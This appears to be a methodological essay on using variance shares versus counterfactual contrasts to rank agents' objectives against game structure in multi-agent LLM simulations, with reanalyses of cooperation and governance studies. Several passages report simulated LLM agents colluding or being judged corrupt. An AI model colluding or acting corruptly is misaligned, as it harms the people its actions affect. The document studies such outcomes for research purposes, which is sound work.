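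Both differences weaken Lewontin's critique. A designer who has the full table of outcomes can read effects directly from it, and a good design can keep one factor's effect out of the other's share of the variance.

A simulation has no natural population, whereas Jensen's figure of 80% was at least meant to describe people who existed. Bourrat allows that an experimental design can create an artificial population, and distinguishes actual difference makers, whose variation within the population changes the outcome there, from potential ones, which would change it under some possible intervention. A variance share from a grid therefore shows how much difference objectives actually made within the grid, but few people care about the grid for its own sake. Unless somebody specifies a population that the grid's weights represent, the result applies only to that artificial population.

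The boundary between the factors is also less clear than in biology, because a language model receives both objectives and rules as text. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) found that describing the same payoff matrix in moral language raised average payoffs, especially when two agents played each other. The experimenter has to decide whether that wording belongs to the game or to the agents' objectives, and that decision affects each factor's share of the variance.

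Objectives can also change during a run, unlike a genotype, which normally stays the same for life. In *Interactive Alignment*, constitutions change at some stages of the simulation, and alignment declines over time, faster under some initial constitutions than others. Any changes the economy makes to the agents' principles during the run count as part of the effect of their initial constitution.

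These three differences strengthen the critique. The simulator can measure more than the geneticist, but she has to choose what nature or convention fixed for the geneticist, and the variance shares depend on those choices.

### Four meanings of "matters more"

People who ask which factor matters more may want to know any of four things, and each calls for a different quantity.

| Question | Quantity | Extra information |
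|---|---|---|
| Which factor accounts for more variation in a stated population of deployments? | Variance shares, weighted to match the deployments | How often each combination of objectives and structure occurs |
| Which of two named changes moves the outcome more? | The difference in outcome that each change makes | The starting point, both end points and the background |
| Which change is the better use of a given effort? | The improvement that the same effort buys on each side | Costs, feasible changes and chances of success |
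| Which factor would matter outside the tested conditions? | Predicted effects in the new conditions | Evidence that the measured relationships hold there |

Variance shares suit the question of why some deployed systems fail and others don't, because it is a question about variation, but only if the weights come from real deployments. In the earlier worked example, the four cells were 90, 70, 60 and 20, and equal weights gave objectives 61.5% and structure 34.6%. If instead 95% of deployed agents are aligned, half of deployments have strong rules, and the two are independent, the variances become 76 for objectives, 110.25 for structure and 4.75 for the interaction, out of a total of 191. Objectives then account for 39.8% and structure for 57.7%. The agents behave as before in every cell, but objectives account for less of the variation because misaligned agents are rarer.

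A claim about variation also depends on how the experimenters score the outcome. *SocioVerse2* (2026) concludes that task structure accounts for more of the variation than model choice. It compares GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B on tasks that include flocking, rumour spreading and a prisoner's dilemma tournament, and scores how closely each model matches a reference. In the tournament, the fixed strategies leave almost no room for random differences, so any deviation in a strategy's score counts in full. The flocking measures detect small errors in direction. Some of the variation between tasks may therefore come from how strict each score is. The ranking of task structure above model choice is also based on only three models and the chosen tasks, and a different mix of deployments could reverse it.

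The weights may depend on the game. Huynh and colleagues used the payoffs from their experiments to simulate a population in which agents copy others that earn more. Within a group, agents that contribute less earn more on average, unless missing the target makes the loss certain, because all members share the same pool and face the same catastrophe. When the population was a single group of six, copying favoured the model that contributed least, and group success fell. In larger populations that mixed at random, copying favoured a model that contributed exactly its fair share, provided the risk was moderate or high. If users keep the agents that earn them the most, some objectives will become common in some games and rare in others. A crossed grid removes this association between objectives and games, so an analyst who wants shares for deployments has to restore it.

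### Northcott's critique and his alternative

Northcott (2008), in *Can ANOVA Measure Causal Strength?*, argues that analysis of variance (ANOVA), which biologists use to measure the strength of causes, is badly suited to the purpose. He imagines three breeds of plant, each grown with each of three fertilisers. The average heights are 80, 50 and 20 for the fertilisers and 55, 50 and 45 for the breeds, with no interaction. The sum of squares, which is the variance multiplied by the nine cells, is 5,400 for fertiliser and 150 for breed. On this measure, fertiliser is much the stronger cause.

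But suppose a farmer uses the three fertilisers and the three breeds in equal proportions, and can afford only one change. Northcott works out what different changes would add to the average height of 50:

| Change | Added height |
|---|---|
| Best fertiliser from one-third to 40% of plants | 3 |
| Best fertiliser from one-third to one-half | 7.5 |
| Best breed from one-third to two-thirds | 2.5 |
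| Best breed from one-third to all plants | 5 |

If the farmer's budget would pay for either the larger fertiliser change or the smaller breed change, she should choose fertiliser. If the reverse is true, she should choose breed. The analysis of variance for her current fields is the same in both cases, so she cannot use it to work out which case applies.

Northcott proposes to measure the strength of a cause C for an effect E as

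E(C1 & W) − E(C0 & W).

C1 is the actual level of the cause, C0 is the level we compare it with, and W is the background, which stays the same except for changes caused by switching between C0 and C1. Controlled experiments rely on the same reasoning. The formula works for a single plant as well as for a population, and it gives the size of an effect in its own units, while analysis of variance gives only a proportion of the variation in a group. The formula also works when variance is the real concern. For example, a supplier who needs plants of uniform height can let E be the variance of height.

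Northcott's *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance* (2006) adds an example with a strong interaction. A farmer has an old greenhouse and an old strain of plant, and can replace one of them. The yields are:

| | Old greenhouse | New greenhouse | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old strain | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| New strain | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| Mean | 6 | 4 | 5 |

The new strain would add 4 and the new greenhouse 2, so she should buy the strain. But both strains average 5, so the sum of squares is 0 for strain and 4 for greenhouse. Northcott concludes that she would have to choose the greenhouse if she relied on analysis of variance.

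This is somewhat unfair to the method. The interaction accounts for 16 of the total sum of squares of 20, and the new greenhouse does worse on average than the old one, so the full analysis would not lead anyone to buy it. Northcott admits that people would use common sense here, but thinks that if they need it, the method can't be a satisfactory definition of causal strength. The example does show why main effects can mislead, because they include the yield of 2 from replacing both, which is irrelevant to a farmer who can replace only one.

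Simulations suit Northcott's formula because the experimenter can keep background conditions fixed. *Interactive Alignment* runs each initial constitution ten times in the same economy, using the same set of random seeds for each. The reported alignment share ranges from 13.9% under one constitution to 26.7% under another. The difference of 12.8 percentage points is the strength, in Northcott's sense, of replacing the first constitution with the second in that economy. To rank this change against a change in the economy's rules, the experimenters would have to choose a specific rule change and simulate it too.

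The formula depends on a choice of contrast just as much as variance shares depend on a choice of ranges. Northcott accepts this, and says that the strength of a cause has no unique value even after we have specified the effect. His formula therefore compares only one change in objectives with one change in structure from a given starting point, and can't show that objectives matter more than structure in general. A researcher who wanted structure to seem more important could compare a drastic change in the rules with a slight change in the agents' instructions.

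Northcott's 2006 paper mentions a neutral level, at which the cause is completely absent, as a possible default for C0. This doesn't help compare whole factors, because the result would usually be a tie. A corn plant 145 cm tall would have no height without genes or without an environment, so each gets the full 145 cm. Similarly, an agent with nothing to pursue has no reason to choose any move, and without a game it has no moves to choose from.

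Northcott also says that analysis of variance never incorporates a counterfactual, meaning a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. That may be true of data from an uncontrolled population, but in a designed experiment the variance of a main effect is an average of contrasts, because the variance of any set of numbers is half the average squared difference between two independent random draws. If we draw twice from the fertiliser averages of 80, 50 and 20, there are nine equally likely ordered pairs. Three pairs differ by 0, four by 30 and two by 60. The average squared difference is 1,200, and half of that is 600. Multiplying by the nine cells gives 5,400, Northcott's figure.

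So the analysis uses contrasts, but it squares them and averages over all those in the design. The result is a poor guide to any single change, but it can still be a useful summary of a large grid, which contains more contrasts than anyone could take in. The 250 cells of Han and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma study allow 2,125 comparisons in which only the model, only the language or only the payoff scale differs. Northcott is right that someone choosing between two specific changes should compare them directly. He concludes that ratios of variances are unsatisfactory measures of causal strength, but they can still be useful for describing how outcomes vary across a population.

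### The same effort and new conditions

Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru's conclusion about what alignment work should target is a claim about effort, so to support it they would need to know what the same money or time could achieve on each side. Northcott's farmer example avoids this problem only because he stipulates that the farmer's options cost the same.

Suppose a company in the worked example starts with misaligned agents and weak rules, and so has a cooperation rate of 20%. Aligning the agents would add 50 points and strengthening the rules would add 40. If alignment takes two units of effort and the rules take one, alignment adds 25 points per unit and the rules add 40. With one unit available, the company can only strengthen the rules. With two, it should align the agents, because strengthening the rules would add 10 points less and leave a unit unused. With three, it can do both and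 gain 70 points. The better choice depends on how much effort is available as well as the gain per unit. A real comparison would also have to account for the chance that either project fails.

The feasible changes also differ between organisations. A developer can retrain a model, while a company that rents the model may only be able to edit its prompt and the rules around it. Huynh and colleagues tested a prompt edit that told the models that only their own final cash payoff mattered. Most models then contributed less at zero risk, where contributing could not benefit them. But only GPT-5.6 Luna contributed little at low risk and its fair share at high risk.

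Predictions about untested conditions need evidence of invariance and stability. Bourrat uses "invariance" for whether a relationship holds at other levels of the cause, and "stability" for whether it holds against other backgrounds. Huynh and colleagues' experiment shows that a result can fail to hold when only the partners change. Most of the models seemed to be dependable cooperators when grouped with copies of themselves. In groups that mixed two models, a single agent that stopped contributing in the last round often made the group miss its target if the others had contributed exactly their fair share, while groups that had contributed extra could still reach it.

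If the five scripted partners never contribute, the group cannot reach 120, so the sixth player's best response is to contribute nothing. The best response is the same if the partners always contribute 4, because the group then succeeds without the sixth player. No model consistently found the best responses, and two kept contributing after the outcome was settled. An analyst who assumed the models would follow their incentives would therefore have mispredicted their behaviour. Asking the models would not have helped much either, because several correctly identified which strategy earned more at a given risk and then contributed about the same amount anyway.

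Ye and colleagues likewise found that the same change in how a prompt presents information had one effect when an agent faced a fixed opponent and a different effect when two agents played each other. Researchers who make claims about new settings therefore need to run tests in at least some of them. *Cooperative Profiles* attempts one such test by using how models play its six games to predict how well teams of those models do scientific work.

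### The missing common unit

Even a complete response surface doesn't show how large a change in objectives corresponds to a given change in structure. Huynh and colleagues raised the risk in steps of 0.1 and, separately, told the agents to care only about their own payoff. Nothing in the experiment determines whether that instruction is a larger or smaller change than one step of risk.

A numerical scale for one factor doesn't solve the problem. In Han and colleagues' study, the highest payoff scale is 100,000 times the lowest, but the incentives are the same at every scale. Ranking payoffs against personas over this range would first require deciding whether to measure the change in the numbers or the change in the incentives. The effect of the personas also depends on the payoff scale, so a step from "selfish" to "cooperative" has no fixed size. When no payoff shown exceeded 1, all five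 models cooperated more under the selfish persona than under the cooperative one, but Claude and Gemini did the opposite at larger scales.

The philosopher Elliott Sober conjectured in 1988 that we can ask how much each cause contributed only if the causes produce their effects in commensurable ways. Northcott (2005), in *Comparing apples with oranges*, disagrees. He imagines a small dog that moves towards its owner partly because the owner calls and partly because a gust of wind pushes it. A call and a gust have no common unit, but each would have moved the dog some distance by itself, and we can compare the distances. Two lightning bolts do have a common unit, energy, but if a chemical reaction needs both to start, neither deserves more credit, even if one bolt is larger. Northcott concludes that the comparison depends on whether the effects are separable, meaning that at least one cause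 could produce some of the effect alone.

We can compare changes in objectives and game structure even though the two are not separable in this sense. Northcott illustrates this with speech, which needs both a brain and vocal cords. Neither is more important in absolute terms, yet a major stroke may reduce someone's power of speech far more than a hoarse throat does. Comparing two specific changes requires no common unit, because we measure both by their effect on the same outcome. Ranking the factors themselves is harder, because it requires a reason for comparing one particular change in objectives with one particular change in structure. There are at least three places to find such a reason.

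Variance shares implicitly use each factor's observed spread as its unit. Suppose the outcome depends linearly on a factor, with slope b, and the factor has standard deviation s. If the factors don't interact, its contribution to the variance is b²s². Bourrat points out that such a measure combines the effect per unit with the range of the cause, and that the two can't be separated within it. Comparing two shares therefore means comparing the squared effects of a typical difference in each factor. This is reasonable when the spread comes from deployments, but when it comes from a grid, the unit depends on the values the experimenter happened to choose.

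Changes can also be measured by effort, so that two changes are the same size if they take the same effort. This suits a funder or a company with a fixed budget, but how much of one change equals a given amount of another depends on who is paying and what they are able to change.

A forecaster could instead compare changes that informed people consider equally likely over some period. For example, she could ask experts how large an improvement in agents' objectives has a one-in-ten chance of happening within five years, ask the same about rules, and simulate both. The experts might disagree, and the changes they describe might fall outside the range tested so far.

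These units can rank the same factors differently. If almost every company now uses similar rules, structure will have a small observed spread and account for little of the variation between deployments. But a regulator might still be able to change those rules cheaply, and so improve outcomes more than by spending the same amount on training better agents.

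## Choosing the ranges and levels of each factor

Before running anything, an experimenter has to turn the comparison she wants to make into a list of levels for each factor. The levels she chooses can determine the variance shares she gets. This is easiest to see in an invented model, where we know exactly how much each factor affects the outcome.

### How width determines a share

Let d be the agents' misalignment, from 0 for agents that want what their principals want to 1 for the worst agents under consideration. Let t be temptation, meaning how much the game rewards rule-breaking, also from 0 to 1. Suppose the harm the agents cause is

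Y = a·d + b·t,

where a and b are the harm added by one unit of each. The experimenter samples d evenly over a range of width w_d and, independently, t over a range of width w_t.

A variable spread evenly over a width w has a variance of w²/12. Multiplying the variable by a multiplies its variance by a², so misalignment contributes a²w_d²/12 and temptation contributes b²w_t²/12. The two factors are independent and don't interact, so the total variance is the sum of these. The 12s cancel, which leaves

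share of d = a²w_d² / (a²w_d² + b²w_t²).

The effects a and b depend on the agents and the game, but the experimenter chooses the widths. Suppose a = b, so a unit of misalignment does as much harm as a unit of temptation. If w_d is 0.1 and w_t is 0.5, misalignment's share of the variance is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.25), or 3.8%. Swapping the widths raises it to 96.2%. Two teams studying the same agents in the same game could therefore publish opposite rankings of the two factors because they chose different widths, even if neither made a mistake.

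The choice of ranges matters because people often want to ask whether small deviations in agents' objectives matter more than the game the agents play. Studying only small deviations restricts d to a narrow range. If t isn't similarly restricted, misalignment will get a small share of the variance unless its effect per unit is much larger. With widths of 0.1 for d and 0.5 for t, the effect per unit of d would have to be more than five times that of t for misalignment to get the larger share. There may be good reasons to focus on small deviations, for example if developers expect to remove the large ones. But the researcher should then describe the result as a comparison between a small change in objectives and a large change in structure.

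The number of levels matters as well as their range. The variance of k evenly spaced levels across a width w is w²(k + 1) / (12(k − 1)). Two levels, one at each end, give w²/4. Ten levels give about 0.10w², because most of them lie closer to the middle. If two factors have equal effects and equal widths, but one has two levels and the other has ten, the first accounts for 71% of the variance and the second for 29%. Designs with unequal numbers of levels are common. For example, Han and colleagues gave each agent one of two personas and used ten payoff scales.

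This problem is well known in sensitivity analysis, the study of how a model's output depends on its inputs, where variance shares are called Sobol' indices. *Embedding Model-form Uncertainty in Probabilistic Calibration of Digital Twins for Bridges* (2026) warns that a poor choice of ranges can artificially inflate some indices, and that overly narrow ranges make a factor look less influential than it is. In *Global sensitivity analysis workflows and rankings*, Newman, Naha and colleagues (2025) applied seven methods of sensitivity analysis to three environmental simulators. The methods generally ranked the inputs similarly, but the choice of ranges was "particularly critical" for all of them and could change the rankings considerably. Confirming a ranking with a second statistical method on the same ranges therefore does not solve the problem.

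### Why location matters too

In the additive model, the position of a range does not affect the variance shares. Sampling d from 0 to 0.2 gives the same shares as sampling it from 0.8 to 1.0. This is no longer true when the factors interact.

Suppose instead that Y = d·t. Fully aligned agents then do no harm at any level of temptation, and misaligned agents do none when they have nothing to gain. Let t range from 0 to 1, and let d range over an interval of width 0.2 centered on its mean, m. Temptation averages 0.5, so the average harm at a given d is d/2, with variance 0.25 × 0.2²/12. The average harm at a given t is m·t, with variance m²/12. The interaction is (d − m)(t − 0.5), and its variance is the product of the variances of d and t.

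| | d from 0 to 0.2 | d from 0.8 to 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Variance from misalignment | 0.00083 | 0.00083 |
| Variance from temptation | 0.00083 | 0.06750 |
| Variance from interaction | 0.00028 | 0.00028 |
| Share of misalignment | 42.9% | 1.2% |
| Share of temptation | 42.9% | 98.4% |
| Share of interaction | 14.3% | 0.4% |

Misalignment contributes the same amount of variance in both columns. Its share is much smaller for the badly misaligned agents because temptation has nine times the effect on them, and so contributes 81 times the variance. A laboratory that tested only these agents would conclude that the game accounts for almost all the variance, although the game has so much influence only because the agents are so misaligned.

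When two independent factors multiply, their main-effect shares are proportional to the squares of their relative spreads, where the relative spread is the standard deviation divided by the mean. Any range that starts at zero has the same relative spread, so widening the range of misalignment, d, from 0–0.2 to 0–1 doesn't change the shares at all. In the additive model, the same change would increase misalignment's share. The correction for an unfair choice of ranges therefore depends on how the factors combine, which is usually what the experimenter is trying to find out.

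The location of a factor's range can also matter without an interaction, if the factor's effect is nonlinear. Qian and Mahdi use the example Y = X1² + X2X3 + X4. A small change in X1 has a fifth of the effect of the same change in X4 when every input is 0.1, and 1.8 times the effect when every input is 0.9.

A researcher who samples evenly must still choose whether to draw the values or their logarithms evenly. Han and colleagues multiplied their payoffs by ten values from 0.01 to 1,000, two of which were 0.1 or less. Drawing multipliers evenly from that range would put 99% of them above 10 and only about one in 11,000 at 0.1 or less. Drawing their logarithms evenly would put a fifth at 0.1 or less, the same fraction as in the study. Cooperation changed most near the low end, so an experiment with evenly drawn multipliers would probably have found a much smaller effect of payoff scale.

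### Thresholds and saturation

Some factors have almost no effect until they reach a critical level. *Indirect tipping* (2026) studies this in populations of language-model agents that have settled on a convention. The convention can survive a minority committed to an alternative until that minority exceeds a critical fraction of the population, and then collapse quickly. Estimates of the critical fraction vary widely, so an experimenter may not know in advance which range of levels will include it.

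Suppose a convention collapses whenever more than 25% of the agents are committed to replacing it, and score a collapse as 1 and survival as 0. If the experimenter tries fractions of 0, 10 and 20%, the convention never collapses and the fraction of committed agents gets a variance share of zero. If she adds 30%, one level in four produces a collapse, and the variance is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. With six levels from 0 to 50%, half of them produce a collapse and the variance reaches its maximum of 0.25. If she tries only 30, 40 and 50%, the convention always collapses and the variance is zero again. Widening the range can also lower the variance, as happens when she extends the six levels to eleven, from 0 to 100%, because the added levels all produce a collapse.

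A design may cover nearly all the possible levels of one factor but only a few levels of another. *Alignment Tipping Process* calls the collusion threshold the "dominant factor" behind the erosion of alignment in its simulations. An agent that colludes gets a high reward if enough of the eight agents join in and a low one if they don't, while an agent that refuses gets a medium reward. The four thresholds range from requiring a single partner to requiring everyone, but the agents ran on only three versions of a model. A model whose agents never colluded would have produced the same result at all four thresholds. The threshold may well have mattered most for the models in the study, but the design gave it much more room to show an effect than it gave the choice of model.

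Saturation can also hide a factor's effect. A rate can't rise above 100% or fall below 0%, so once it reaches either limit, a factor that pushes it further in the same direction appears to have no effect. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), models play games such as the prisoner's dilemma after receiving a score for how similar their co-player is to them. When the experimenters increased the benefit of cooperation, Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma cooperated almost 100% of the time once the similarity score reached 10 to 30%. If the experimenters had tested these models only with scores above 30% at that benefit level, similarity would have seemed unimportant. With smaller benefits, cooperation rose at higher scores, so the same range could have shown a substantial effect. The range needed for one factor can therefore depend on the level of another.

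Saturation also depends on how the experimenter measures the outcome. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) reports how often six models cooperated in a contribution game before the experimenters added any institutions:

| Model | Cooperation rate (%) | Mean contribution (of 20 tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 100 | 10.0 |
| GPT-4o | 99.7 | 9.95 |
| Gemini | 96 | 12.0 |
| DeepSeek | 64 | 8.44 |
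| Grok | 16 | 1.52 |
| Qwen | 0 | 0.00 |

An institution could not raise Claude's cooperation rate, but it could still double Claude's contribution. The experimenters would therefore learn more from the contributions about whether an institution helps already cooperative models. Pilot runs can show which measures have room to both rise and fall.

Qian and Mahdi point out that sensitivity analysis averages over regions where a system behaves in qualitatively different ways, without distinguishing between them. A share of 20% could mean that a factor has a moderate effect throughout its range, or that it has no effect over most of the range and a large effect at one point. If a range crosses a threshold, it is usually better to report the shares on each side as well as for the whole range.

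### How the choice of models affects a governance claim

Adding a level to one factor can also change the other factor's share of the variance. In Han and colleagues' study, Grok's cooperation rate ranged from 27.4% to 91.0% across the payoff scales, while no other model's rate varied by more than 24.3 percentage points. When they removed Grok, the main effect of payoff scale fell from 5.8% of the variance to 0.9%, although each of the four remaining models still responded to the scale. They conclude that the pooled effect describes one model rather than language models in general.

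This problem has larger consequences for Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru's ranking of governance above model identity among models below saturation. Their broadest measure is governance failure. A run counts as a failure if the judge flags at least one segment of its transcript as corrupt with enough severity and confidence. The percentages of failed runs were:

| Model | Communist | Socialist | Federal | Mean |
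|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-mini | 87.5 | 30 | 75 | 64.2 |
| claude-4-5-sonnet | 40 | 10 | 80 | 43.3 |
| qwen3.5-0.8b | 100 | 70 | 90 | 86.7 |
| qwen3.5-2b | 100 | 100 | 90 | 96.7 |
| qwen3.5-4b | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| qwen3.5-9b | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The paper doesn't report variance shares, but they can be calculated from these rates with the main-effect formula, giving every cell equal weight. For gpt-5-mini and claude-4-5-sonnet alone, the grand mean is 53.75. The two models' means are 10.4 points above and below it, so the variance due to the model is about 109. The means for the three governance regimes are 63.75, 20 and 77.5, and their variance is 601. The total variance of the six cells is 824, so the model accounts for 13% of it and governance for 73%.

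The next table repeats this calculation as the Qwen models are added one at a time, and for the paper's two narrower measures. Core corruption counts only eight of the judge's fourteen categories, such as bribery, embezzlement and fraud. Severe core corruption also requires a severity of at least 4 out of 5. Each entry gives the percentage of variance due to the model, then the percentage due to governance. The rest is interaction, which here includes any noise in the cell rates. None of these shares come from the paper.

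| Models included | Governance failure | Core corruption | Severe core corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-mini and claude-4-5-sonnet | 13 / 73 | 24 / 34 | 6 / 41 |
| … and qwen3.5-0.8b | 37 / 47 | 39 / 25 | 39 / 33 |
| … and qwen3.5-2b | 51 / 25 | 59 / 12 | 71 / 9 |
| … and qwen3.5-9b (all but qwen3.5-4b) | 59 / 17 | 70 / 10 | 71 / 11 |
| All six | 63 / 13 | 77 / 7 | 81 / 6 |

Governance accounts for the largest share of variance in all three measures if we include only the first two models. If we add the smallest Qwen model, governance has the largest share only for governance failure, and if we also add the next one, the choice of model has the largest share for all three measures. With all six models, the shares for governance failure are almost the reverse of those for the first two.

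As the list of models grows, the variance due to the model rises from 109 to 450, because the Qwen models fail more often than the others and widen the spread between models. They also fail so often that the regime can make little difference to them, which narrows the gap between the best and worst of the three regime averages from 57.5 points to 20.8. Four of the six models belong to one family and differ in size, so much of the added range reflects capability rather than what the agents are trying to achieve.

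Which factor has the larger share therefore depends on what "below saturation" means. The paper identifies qwen3.5-4b as the model that saturates all three measures and calls the other Qwen models "non-saturating variants". If we exclude only qwen3.5-4b, the choice of model has a larger share than governance on every measure. If we instead exclude every model that reaches 100% in any regime, only gpt-5-mini and claude-4-5-sonnet remain for governance failure, and governance leads by 73% to 13%. The same rule leaves four models for each of the narrower measures, and the choice of model leads by 59% to 12% on core corruption and by 71% to 9% on severe core corruption. Under these rules, governance leads on all three measures only if we select the two models using governance failure and keep them for the other measures.

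Excluding saturated models also biases the variance shares towards governance, because it removes the largest differences between models and keeps the models that respond to governance. A model that fails in every run under every regime is at the ceiling, but it is still evidence that the choice of model matters, since claude-4-5-sonnet failed in only 10% of runs under the socialist template.

There is still a good reason to exclude it, because a ceiling can hide real effects of governance. The study scored 28,112 transcript segments. If they all came from the 180 runs behind these rates, each run had about 156 segments on average. Suppose the judge would flag 6% of a model's segments under one regime and 3% under another, with each segment flagged independently. The second regime halves the amount of corruption, but the chance that a run contains at least one flagged segment is still 1 −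 0.97^156, or 99%, compared with practically 100% under the first. The reported rates would be nearly identical. Counting the flagged segments in each run would show the difference, although Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru had a reason to avoid segment rates, which depend on how the transcript is divided. They acknowledge that differences in run length and transcript volume may still affect their results.

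None of this shows that they miscalculated. They never define "stronger driver" as a larger variance share, and other definitions give different answers. For example, we could compare the largest change each factor produces while the other stays fixed. Moving claude-4-5-sonnet from the socialist to the federal template raises its failure rate by 70 points. Among the first three models in the table, switching models within a regime changes the failure rate by at most 60 points. By this measure, governance is the stronger driver for those three models, but not once we include qwen3.5-2b, which fails 90 points more often than claude-4-5-sonnet under the socialist template.

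They also openly limit the finding to moderate capability, and say that model capacity becomes the binding factor at the extremes. But the variance shares are consistent with this only if "moderate" excludes more models than their wording suggests.

The cells are also small. The gpt-5-mini cells had 8 runs under the communist template, 10 under the socialist and 12 under the federal, and every other cell had 10. With ten runs, a cell whose true rate is 50% has a standard error of about 16 points. The paper's 95% confidence interval for claude-4-5-sonnet's 10% failure rate under the socialist template runs from 0.3% to 44.5%. The individual shares in the table are therefore rough. More runs could change which of two close shares is larger, such as 39% and 33%, but we would still have to choose which models to compare.

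I think the data support the narrower claim that the choice among these three templates was associated with more of the variation in failure rates than the choice between gpt-5-mini and claude-4-5-sonnet. This is useful to someone choosing between those two models, but it gives little support to the general advice that alignment research should shift its focus from models to institutions.

### Ways to justify a range

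The most direct method is to sample the variation that already exists. To explain differences among deployed agents, an experimenter can list the models and rules in use, sample from that list, and weight each by how often it occurs. Existing models differ a great deal. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) describes a benchmark by Affonso in which cooperation varied by a factor of 48 across 25 models and 38 games.

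With only a few models, however, the spread depends heavily on which ones the experimenter picks. The six cooperation rates in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* have a variance of about 1,664 squared percentage points, while those of Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini alone have a variance of about 3.3. A study with just those three models would have about one five-hundredth of the variance between models, so almost any institution could appear to matter more than the choice of model. Experimenters should therefore choose models by a rule they state in advance, such as the most used models on a certain date, instead of by convenience.

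Even a complete list of existing systems can have a restricted range if somebody has screened them. Adoption studies in heritability research have the same problem. Agencies often turn away applicants who don't meet standards of financial security, mental health or marital stability, so adoptive homes differ less than homes in general. *An examination of early socioeconomic status and neighborhood disadvantage as independent predictors*, an adoption study of antisocial behaviour, cites an estimate that this lowers the variance in socioeconomic status by 18%. If socioeconomic status accounted for half the variance of some trait in the general population, and nothing else changed, it would account for 45% among adoptees. Developers also test models before releasing them, so released models probably differ less in their objectives than the models that training can produce. Their spread could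 therefore understate how much objectives would vary if the screening failed.

An experimenter who is more interested in the future can ask specialists which levels are plausible. Newman and colleagues set their ranges this way because they found the published literature too limited or not applicable to their simulators. The specialists reviewed the first results and adjusted the ranges when those results made no sense. In a crop model, for example, they changed some input limits because certain combinations gave more leaf area than they considered reasonable.

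Narrowing a factor's range to exclude outcomes that look absurd is sensible for crops, since people know what a field of barley looks like. It is riskier for AI agents, because an outcome that looks absurd to a specialist may be the failure the simulation is meant to detect. A researcher who narrows the range until such outcomes disappear has assumed that they can't happen. It would be safer to agree on the ranges before seeing any results, and to publish the original analysis if the ranges change later.

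Specialists may also disagree about which situations to include. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), groups of four agents share a common resource, either as equals or with one dominant agent. Adding the dominant agent reduced the survival rate by an average of 64.9% across eleven models. An experimenter who expects agents to work mostly among equals might leave out the dominant agent, and would then find a much smaller effect of game structure than one who expects agents to work under bosses and includes it. Running the simulation can't resolve this disagreement, because it is about how people will use agents.

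A third approach is to set each factor's range to the amount that the same budget could change it. Suppose that d and t both start at 0.5 in the additive model, with a = b, and that the budget could reduce either misalignment by 0.1 or temptation by 0.3. The experimenter would then sample d from 0.4 to 0.5 and t from 0.2 to 0.5. Misalignment would account for 10% of the variance and temptation for 90%.

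The costs are hard to estimate, though, because there is no published price for a 0.1 reduction in misalignment, and the first reduction may be far cheaper than the next. The shares of 90% and 10% also exaggerate the difference, because spending the budget on temptation prevents only three times as much harm as spending it on misalignment. If the experimenter knows the costs well enough to set the ranges, she can compare the two improvements directly, without the shares.

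Often several ranges are defensible. Newman and colleagues describe a proposal by Paleari and Confalonieri for a "sensitivity analysis of the sensitivity analysis". The analyst collects ranges from earlier studies, fits probability distributions to them, draws many sets of ranges from those distributions, and repeats the analysis for each set. Suppose that in the additive model misalignment has twice the effect of temptation per unit, and that the width of each factor's range is equally likely to be anything from 0.1 to 0.5. Misalignment then has the larger share in 86% of draws. This figure is more informative than the shares from a single pair of ranges, though it still depends on which ranges the analyst thought plausible.

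Repeating the analysis can take a lot of computation if each set of ranges needs new simulations. Hart and Gremaud (2018), in *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to distributional uncertainty*, offer a way to check the effect of the weights within a range without further simulation. Their method looks for the change in the inputs' probability distribution, up to a chosen size, that would alter a variance share the most, then reweights the existing runs to estimate the new share. They also cite earlier work in which changing the distributions reversed the order of some factors.

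If an experimenter publishes the outcome in every cell of a factorial design, as Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru did, readers can reweight the results, giving more weight to the models they use or dropping a regime they consider irrelevant. But they can't recover the results for a level that nobody ran. When an experimenter is unsure how wide to make a range, she should therefore run the wider one if she can, with enough levels inside it for readers to calculate the variance shares over the part they care about.

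## Choosing the baseline, the comparison set and the denominator

Each new factor multiplies the number of runs in a factorial design, so many experimenters pick one combination of levels as a baseline and change one factor at a time. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, which gives models a score for how similar their co-player is to them, does this to avoid "a combinatorial explosion of experiments". Its standard experiment is a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with similarity scores from 0 to 100%. The variations change the payoffs, the models' reasoning effort, the wording of the similarity message or the game itself. Crossing the six payoff descriptions with four reasoning settings, three wordings and five games would take 360 set-ups, while changing one factor at a time takes 15.

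Multiplying every payoff by 3 or by 10 made no qualitative difference to the models' decisions. But when 3 or 7 units were added to what a player gains if the co-player cooperates, Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma started cooperating at much lower similarity scores. A simple model in the paper explains both results. In the standard game, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a player who cooperates alone gets 0. Suppose a player expects the other to defect if she defects, and to cooperate with probability s, the similarity score, if she cooperates. Cooperating then gives her 2s on average and defecting gives her 1, so cooperating is better when s is above 50%. Multiplying the payoffs by 10 changes these values to 20s and 10, so the threshold stays at 50%. Adding 3 units to the gain from the co-player's cooperation changes them to 5s and 1, so the threshold falls to 20%.

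An experimenter who had tried only the multiplications could have concluded that payoffs don't matter. Someone who had tested only GPT-5.4 mini could have concluded the same, because it defected whatever the payoffs were.

The design also leaves out combinations of settings that could change the results. When the prompt described the co-player as a certain percentage "different" instead of "similar", Gemma stopped cooperating unless the difference was 0%. A larger benefit from cooperation might have restored its cooperation, but no run combined the new wording with the new payoffs.

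### When harm needs both conditions

Suppose agents cause harm only if they are misaligned and the rules are weak. The harm rate is 100% in that cell and 0% in the other three. The effect of changing one factor then depends entirely on the baseline:

| Baseline | Effect of changing objectives | Effect of changing rules |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned, strong rules | 0 | 0 |
| Aligned, weak rules | +100 | 0 |
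| Misaligned, strong rules | 0 | +100 |
| Misaligned, weak rules | −100 | −100 |

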